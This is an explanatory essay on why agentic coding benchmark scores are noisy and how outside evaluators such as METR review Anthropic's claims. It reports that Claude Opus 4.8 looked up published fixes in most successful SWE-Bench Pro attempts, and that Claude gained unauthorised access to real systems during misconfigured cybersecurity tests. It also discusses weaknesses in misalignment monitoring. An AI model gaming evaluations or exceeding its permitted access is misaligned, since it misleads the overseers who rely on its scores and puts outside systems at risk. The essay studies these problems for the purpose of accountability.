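According to Vals AI, Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in which an agent types commands to do things like train a model or administer a system. Engineers at Anthropic noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Errors in the company's cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, were causing up to 6 percent of tasks to fail. The cluster reserved the recommended processors and memory for each task, but killed the task as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's host let tasks exceed their limits briefly.

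The engineers then ran the whole test under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives the results of this 2026 experiment:

| Resources | Infrastructure failures | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | within the noise |
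| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes, and most of the attempts that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6 points, so at least 2 points of the gain must have come from solutions that need generous resources.

One task involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models began by installing a standard set of data science packages, and under the strict memory limit they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit. Both approaches are reasonable, so the memory limit partly determines which AI model looks better.

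The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. Across ten attempts at each of 227 problems, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

### Sampling error

Testers usually judge such differences by comparing them with the sampling error. If a model has probability p of solving each of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

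√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model succeeds on 50 percent of 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. By chance alone, about a third of such tests would give scores more than 5 points away from the model's true success rate.

On a single run of 100 tasks, testers could therefore mistake the 6-point effect of memory limits for chance. Using 10,000 tasks would reduce sampling error to 0.5 points, but the effect of memory limits would remain because it shifts the score in one direction.

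Leaderboards can also make scores look more certain than they are. Snorkel AI lists the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at 84.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.1 points either way. One attempt at each of 89 tasks would give an interval of about 7.5 points either way. The narrower interval must come from repeated attempts at the same tasks, so it is little help in predicting how the agent would do on different tasks.

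In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, from three models in two harnesses to measure how much repeated attempts vary. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where one might expect identical answers. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of at least 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be luck.

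Anthropic's engineers advise doubting any lead of less than 3 points on such tests until the testers have documented and matched their settings.

### The choice of harness

Changing the whole harness can matter more than changing its memory limits. Snorkel AI gives these scores for two Google models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the test:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
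| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 65.8% |

Google's newer model scores 8 points lower than its older one in Terminus 2, a harness from Terminal-Bench's developers, but the two score the same in Google's own harness. Someone who used only one of these harnesses could be wrong about whether Google had made progress.

Testers also sometimes have to leave tasks out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solves 70 percent of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8 to 71.4 percent.

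### Why OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Together these flaws make high scores misleading, because near the top of the scale a better score may mean more memorisation. Suppose 10 percent of the tasks reject every correct solution except the one the original programmer wrote. A model that solves every problem in its own way gets 90 percent, while one that has memorised the original solutions can get 100.

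The tests can also be too lenient. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Since some errors lower the score and others raise it, testers can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Replacement tests have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed about the same share of its tasks, 28 of 89, for version 2.1. Agents had failed some of these tasks because of mismatched resources or faulty specifications. After the changes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.1 points higher in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, twice the effect of removing memory limits.

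Internet access can distort scores too. Cursor used an agent to audit attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix, instead of working it out, in 63 percent of its successful attempts. Cursor then blocked access to the record of past code changes and restricted internet access. Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Cursor sells Composer, so the larger drop for its own model makes the study more believable. Opus had looked up fixes for problems worth about 55 points but lost only 14, so it could apparently have solved most of those problems without the published fixes.

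### Faults in the serving software

A sound test can still give the wrong score if the company is serving the model incorrectly. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic explains that it serves Claude on three kinds of hardware and through three services: its own, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The three bugs were:

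- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.
- A misconfiguration corrupted some output, adding odd characters or breaking code.
- A compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for a chip, mistranslated the routine that finds the most probable next tokens. Claude therefore gave worse answers more often than it should have.

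The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The symptoms differed by platform and model, which made the causes hard to identify.

Ordinary tests can easily miss such a fault. Suppose 16 percent of requests go to bad servers, where the success rate is 50 percent instead of 70. The overall rate falls by 0.16 × 20, or 3.2 points. A tester would need about 1,700 independent attempts before the fault and another 1,700 during it for this fall to be twice its standard error. Users whose requests reached the bad servers would see a 20-point drop.

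The fixes also arrived at different times. FAUN.dev's timeline shows that Anthropic first corrected the routing on September 4, but didn't finish the fix on Vertex AI until September 16 or on Bedrock until September 18. It reversed the compiler fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Claude Opus 3 on September 12. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the discovery that Opus 3 was affected to September 12 as well. For about two weeks, a tester could have got different results from the same model on different services.

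Outsiders know these details because Anthropic decided to publish them. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it doesn't usually share this much about its infrastructure.

Open-weight models allow more variation because any company can host them with its own chips, number formats and serving software. Anyone with enough hardware can also run the published weights and compare the results with a host's. Suppose the two runs get different results on 30 of 500 tasks, and the host's version fails 22 that the checker's run passes and passes 8 that it fails. The host's version then scores 14/500, or 2.8 points, lower. Only the 30 disagreements affect the comparison, so the standard error of the difference is about √30/500, or 1.1 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it would be too small to detect if each version were tested on a separate sample of 500 tasks.

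### When more spending buys better results

A single score per model also doesn't show what each model can do on the same budget. Suppose model A solves 60 percent of problems at $2 per attempt and model B solves 50 percent at 50 cents. For $2, B can make four attempts. If the attempts are independent and a program can recognise a correct answer, B solves 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller, but B could still be the better choice.

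Tom Cunningham's July 2026 report for METR, *Notes*, surveys ways to measure agents as spending changes. One is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy below that budget and the person above it.

Researchers estimated agents' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun. Two experienced contributors said in interviews that making the program 1 percent faster takes about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which the researchers rounded to $2,500. They then had agents try to improve the program that set a record of 85.56 seconds, and estimated horizons of $0 to $3,000. With $3,000, an agent with a $3,000 horizon would match a person's improvement of 1.2 percent (3,000/2,500). With $10,000, a person could achieve about 4 percent, and the agent would achieve less.

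GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only appeared to. When the researchers timed those two models' final programs again, they were no faster than the original. An agent that keeps its best result tends to keep one that was fast by chance. If it times 50 equally fast programs and the timings have a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the best will look about 0.22 seconds faster than average.

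This measure also depends on the harness. The agents had continuous access to four servers with eight chips each, and in most runs experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost. A more economical harness would have reduced the cost, though the researchers doubt it would have changed the horizons much. The result also doesn't show what a person and an agent could achieve together, and it will understate an agent's ability if earlier agents have already found the easy improvements.

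### When tests become too easy

An expenditure horizon exists only if the agent eventually falls behind people. If the agent keeps improving as cheaply as people do, its curve never crosses theirs. Ordinary tests reach a similar limit when models solve nearly all the problems in them.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

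In the title of their November report, Kinniment and colleagues write that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Their update to METR's time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take people, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. At $150 an hour, paying one person to spend 160 hours on a task costs $24,000, and one person's time is a poor estimate of how long others would need.

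METR also tested judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show weaknesses that a coding test would miss, but they depend on the opinions of people at one organisation, so other researchers can't check them as easily as they can rerun a program.

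### Four levels of access

As tests become less informative, evaluators rely more on what a company lets them see.

| Access | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Public | Whether the released model gets roughly the reported score |
| Early | The same before release, often with private tasks |
| Internal models | What the company can already do with models it hasn't released |
| Training records | Whether computation, methods or AI assistance explains the progress |

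Outside evaluators' early access to a model can be quite limited. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning, and ran a small number of tests. Its main evidence came from Anthropic, which provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. A review like this can catch inconsistencies, but it can't independently confirm most of the scores.

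Access to internal models matters because the public ones may give a misleading picture of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate, but that the internal models rule out that conclusion.

Researchers with access to training records can learn things they couldn't learn by testing a finished model. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving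 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident from these records that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. An outsider with only test scores could not have ruled this out. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so it had to rely on scores that Anthropic had measured itself.

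Preparing for outside review can also expose problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that its search had missed, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

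### What METR saw and the public did not

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version but saw no other records, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

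The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

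The redactions also affected a claim about the speed of research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but omitted the doubt about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

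METR's longer study had heavier redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could publish those conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of the removed evidence.

Dario Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR also discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. Its public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that these ties don't determine its findings.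 But they don't answer the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

### A minimum disclosure

A company that publishes a capability score should give enough detail for others to repeat the test and understand what the result means:

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Harness | Name and version, prompts, tools and internet access |
| Resource limits | Time limit, and both the guaranteed and maximum memory and processors |
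| Attempts | Number per task, tasks left out, and how the company chose the final answer |
| Cost | Average spending per task, including any experiments |
| Model version | Exact version, reasoning setting, hosting service and test dates |
| Training computation | Total FLOP and how the company counted them |

The first five are enough to check a score. Training computation is also needed to check a company's claim that better methods, and not just a larger run, improved the model.

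Anthropic's engineers want tests to specify two resource limits, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores are nearly the same at either limit. Gian Segato, who wrote up their experiment, later devised the method for setting resources in a newer version of Terminal-Bench, according to Marten's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai helped fund the experiments for its leaderboard, so even a public test may depend on companies whose models it ranks.

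Companies have reasons to withhold some of this information. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's study were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competitors who know a model's training computation and scores can tell how efficient the company's methods are. A detailed account of gaps in monitoring could also help someone evade it, and published test problems can end up in training data.

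These reasons don't apply equally to every item. A memory limit or the number of attempts reveals almost nothing about how a company trained its model. A company can publish a few private test problems and let an outside evaluator run the rest.

Training computation is the hardest case. A company could round it to the nearest power of ten, but the true figure could then be about three times higher or lower, enough to hide a threefold gain in efficiency. It could instead give the exact figure to an evaluator in confidence. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's information is sensitive and would tolerate the redactions if they were necessary to get METR's study, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A legislature could demand records that a company would not volunteer, but would need technical staff to interpret them.
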